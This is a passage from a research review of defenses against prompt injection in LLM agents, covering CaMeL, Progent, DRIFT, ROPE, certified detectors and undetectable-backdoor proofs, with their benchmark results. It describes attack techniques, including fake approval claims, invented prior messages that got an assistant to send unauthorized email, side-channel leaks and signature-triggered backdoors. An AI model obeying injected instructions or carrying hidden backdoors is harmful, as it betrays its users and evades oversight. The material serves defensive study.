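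*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. The database could then no longer treat the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so developers have to build the separation outside the model.

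### CaMeL on a harmless request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes all the tool calls.

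*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user wants to tell Bob about a 3pm meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and labels the messages with their source and with who may see them.
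3. The quarantined model picks out an address. The interpreter stores it in a variable, which inherits the labels of the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a message in the channel tells the assistant to delete tomorrow's calendar entries too. The quarantined model may obey, but all it can do is return text. The privileged model never sees the message, so the program still has no step that deletes anything. If $q$ is the user's request, $d$ the untrusted text and $P(q)$ the program, then

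$$\text{tools}(q,d) \subseteq \text{tools}\big(P(q)\big) \qquad \text{for every } d$$

The left side is the set of tools the agent calls, and the right side is the set that appears in the program. If the program has branches, $d$ may determine which one runs, but the attacker can't add a branch. Unlike a search for the worst attack, this argument gives an upper bound on what an attacker can do.

The attacker can still change the address that the quarantined model returns, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. If the policy requires recipients to come from the user, the interpreter blocks the message, even when the address is Bob's, because that address also came from the channel. The user then has to approve the call or type the address.

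### Harms that CaMeL leaves possible

The first injection in this report made an email assistant end its summary with the word "pineapple". CaMeL would not prevent that, because the quarantined model writes the summary and an injection can influence what it writes without calling a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude harms that consist only of text. A misleading summary can do more harm than a stray word if the user acts on it.

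Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a plan looks up a private number and then loads a public web page that many times. The page's owner is never sent the number but can learn it by counting the visits. Security researchers call this a side channel, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two that worked against their own system, including one that used errors an attacker triggers on purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language the plans are written in, because its handling of types and errors makes it hard to guarantee where information flows.

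The argument also depends on correct labels and policies. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's message into the request, the stranger's text reaches the planner. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar weakness with pasted text, though for a different reason.

Some rules are hard to express as a check on a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that disconnects infected computers from a company's network and must get human approval first. They wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule, and most of the rules concerned the order of steps or a step that must eventually happen. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of the seven. Their extension, which checks the whole plan before any of it runs, caught all seven. They chose the rules to be beyond what CaMeL can check, so the score is little evidence of how often such plans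 occur. It does illustrate that a rule protects only against what it describes. The output filter in Deep and colleagues' test had the same limit, since it stopped verbatim leaks but not encoded ones.

### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues, summarizing the original results, report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No injection succeeded within the threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

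CaMeL reduced utility much more in later tests with other models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested it on three of AgentDojo's four suites with five models. With no attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On four of the five models, it reduced utility more than any of the nine other defenses tested.

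One reason is that the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports reasonable utility only after the researchers added the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions. They consider this a modest, one-time job. The policies also reduce utility. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without injections, and it completed 49. In at least 17 of the others, it blocked a plan because the plan broke a security rule. Another 22 failed with both CaMeL and the extension because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix.

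A better planner can't help when the right next step depends on something the agent has yet to read. For example, a checkout page may ask the customer to log in first, and the login page may then send a code by email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 tasks in AgentDojo that need this kind of replanning. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all need it, and CaMeL completed none of them on any of the four models in the main results. No attack succeeded either, but that is little evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. The zero completion rate may exaggerate the problem. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on this benchmark because it requires extensive policies written for each suite, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison on another benchmark for a similar reason.

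CaMeL's security held up better than its utility. In Ma and colleagues' tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded between 0% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a fixed injection did. This is what one would expect if the injection's wording makes no difference. Every success was in the travel suite. One attack there only tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, so these successes may be text-only harms, which are outside CaMeL's claimed protection.

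### Permission rules outside the model

Other systems let an ordinary agent read untrusted text and decide what to do next, but a program outside the agent checks each action. Suppose a user asks our email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The task requires only permission to read mail. If the program enforces that limit, an injection, however persuasive, can't make the assistant forward a message.

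Progent uses an LLM to derive a minimal set of permissions from the user's request, and a rule-based program checks every tool call against them. The LLM can also update the permissions as the agent works, which helps when the task changes, but an attacker could influence those updates. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions, removes instructions from retrieved text, and has an LLM judge whether each later action fits the plan. ROPE traces the source of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content.

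Ma and colleagues tested all three alongside CaMeL. For each defense, the table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the higher ASR from two attacks, one fixed and one adaptive.

| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini | ASR, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 73.7% | 1.8% |
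| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

Progent and ROPE stopped most attacks with little loss of utility. However, the adaptive attacker had only six rounds to improve each injection, which had to work for several user requests. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so an independent test of it would be stronger evidence.

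Progent's small effect on task completion did not carry over to the benchmark of open-ended tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests on that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent, but only to 43.3% with ROPE. Li and colleagues found a similar drop for Progent on GPT-4o. They explain that Progent has difficulty assigning the right permissions when an agent has many tools, and that by the later steps it has blocked almost everything useful.

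Requests that leave the action open, such as "do everything on my to-do list", are the hardest to defend. On GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard detector, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the action open. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, its success rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues point out that for many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data. This stops the attacker but also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

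### Progent against one adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues call for the kind of adaptive testing that broke many detectors, and in June 2026 they published a first attempt on Progent. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and they ran the experiment three times. The adaptive attack targeted the LLM that writes the permissions. It presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the LLM to add it to the permitted list.

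| Suite | No defense | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The reduction from 25.8% to 4.2% is convincing for this agent and this attack. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one it was meant to improve on. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording was also less effective at getting the agent to act. If so, the 2.6% reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defense. The difference between the 4.2% and 2.6% averages is also only four successes. Given the benchmark's number of attacks per suite, the fixed attack succeeded 17 times and the adaptive one 13 times, out of 336 cases each in the two suites where any attack worked.

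Narisetty and colleagues list the main limits of their study. They tested one defense against one family of attacks, with one weak model and few tasks. They left out the travel suite because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops. Progent's developers had used GPT-4o to write permissions, but this team used the same small model that ran the agent. The results varied little across the three runs, which shows only that they are repeatable on these tasks, not that they would hold on others. The team also works for LaunchSafe, which builds its own product on this type of defense.

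Progent lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, or 25.8% with the adaptive attack, and required about 15 times as many LLM calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues name the most important missing test, an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules permit. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, the rules must permit a payment, and the attacker only needs to change who receives it. Progent can restrict the recipient, but unlike CaMeL and ROPE, it doesn't track where the recipient's details came from.

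### Replaying injections that had worked

Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE with injections from AutoPI, the attacker they built to cover many techniques. They took one successful injection from each scenario that AutoPI had broken on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B agent, then retried it once, unchanged, on the agent with each defense in turn. In the 351 scenarios that all three defenses support, 7.7% of the injections worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defenses lowered benign utility by 18 to 32 percentage points.

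As Damianakis and Psounis say, these rates are lower bounds on what AutoPI could achieve, because it wrote the injections for an agent with no defense and couldn't revise the ones that failed. The replay tries a single attack $a$ on each case, whereas the worst-case formula uses the most successful one. The worst-case success rate can be much higher than the replay's, as it was for the paraphrasing defense that Zhan and colleagues attacked. The difference may be smaller for permission rules, since rewording an injection doesn't make a forbidden action permitted, but a replay can't show whether it is.

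Damianakis and Psounis didn't run the replay on CaMeL because they argued that rewriting an injection can't test a system that resists injected text by construction. They are right about CaMeL's plan, which injected text can't change. A useful test of CaMeL would look for side channels, errors in its policies and labels, and harmful values that the policies allow.

### A certificate for a limited set of changes

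Certified defenses apply the same kind of reasoning to a detector. A certificate proves that no change within a defined set can alter the detector's verdict. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example called erase-and-check, which protects a filter for harmful requests against attackers who add text, such as the strings that GCG appends.

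Suppose the filter recognizes a request $R$ as harmful, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to confuse it. The defense runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is exactly $R$, so the attack fails whatever the added tokens are. If $h(x)$ is 1 when the filter flags text $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $x_{-i}$ is $x$ without its last $i$ tokens, the defense computes

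$$H(x) = \max_{0 \le i \le k} h(x_{-i})$$

and for every added text $\alpha$ of at most $k$ tokens,

$$H(R+\alpha) \ge h(R)$$

The certificate covers every suffix of this length, including ones nobody has thought of. Researchers still have to estimate what share of plainly worded harmful requests the filter recognizes, but a random sample is enough. If the filter recognizes 95% of them, an attacker who can only add 20 tokens at the end can't lower that rate.

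The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker does anything else. With 21 added tokens, there may be no version that equals $R$. Kumar and colleagues also cover tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions grows quickly. If the 20 tokens could be anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, there would be more than $10^{20}$ ways to remove them. And if the attacker rewords the request, as PAIR and TAP do, erasing tokens can't recover $R$ because the prompt doesn't contain it.

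The certificate also comes with more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass all 21 checks. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts at each length, the defense could reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. The actual figure would probably be lower, since the versions are so similar that the filter will often give the same result for all of them.

### Backdoors that no test can find

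Proofs can also show what a defense cannot do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an untrusted developer can sell a model with a backdoor that the buyer has no practical way to detect.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer adds a hidden step to the model that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the developer wants. A buyer who can only send inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model answers differently from a clean one. So if the signatures are secure, testing won't reveal the backdoor, no matter how many inputs the buyer tries.

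A buyer who can inspect the model might notice the hidden step, so Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that is undetectable even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof that it is undetectable covers one simple learning method, not the networks behind LLMs, and assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

None of this contradicts the good results described earlier for some backdoor detectors. Researchers tested those detectors on backdoors planted by ordinary training, and most real attackers may use the same method. The proofs rule out the broader claim that a detector can find every backdoor a capable developer might plant.

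They don't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, for tasks in which the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. In the simplest case, the correct answer $f(x)$ is a linear function, so

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. A defender who wants the answer for $x$ can pick a random $r$, ask the model about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract. The model never receives $x$ itself, so a trigger in $x$ has no effect. Nobody knows of such a pattern for the correct answers to ordinary requests in English, so this defense doesn't yet help people who use chatbots. An operator can also limit what a backdoored model is able to do. CaMeL, for instance, keeps a trigger in a stranger's document away from the model that plans, though it can't do the same for a trigger in the user's own request.

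### Whether agents can ever resist every injection

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data can't fully solve prompt injection. One of its examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really did approve it, which the agent can't tell from the wording.

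They turn this into a short theorem. Imagine two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both. Then

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the real request}} = 1$$

Lowering the probability of one error raises the probability of the other by the same amount, and at least one of the two is 50% or more. Training can't change this, because the proof uses nothing about the agent except what it can see.

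Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the theorem applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and better verification can remove the pair. If the agent can look up approvals in a system that the attacker can't write to, it can tell the real request from the fake one. They reply that each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can always invent others. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents act more independently. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

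The theorem also doesn't account for how often each situation occurs or how much harm each mistake does. If one approval in a thousand is fake, an agent that believes them all makes one mistake per thousand, while an agent that refuses them all makes 999. A company may still prefer the agent that refuses if a wrong payment costs far more than a delay.

Their experiments show how badly current models can judge such claims. An LLM attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorized the assistant to send anything. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, the attacker got the assistant to send an email within three series of up to 15 attempts. The original, unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of scenarios. The most common trick was to include a fake earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

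However, the assistant could not check who wrote that message, and it had instructions to act without asking the user. A system that tracks origins would have labeled the invented message as part of a stranger's email. CaMeL's plan for summarizing the inbox would not have included sending anything. The 96.7% is therefore evidence about a model that relies on its own judgment, not about the limit in the theorem.

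CaMeL avoids these attacks by preventing the email's text from determining what the assistant does, so it also ignores genuine approvals. Many useful requests depend on untrusted text, such as asking an assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. The usual solution is to ask the user to confirm the action. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm too often stop reading what they approve, and that an attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the model.
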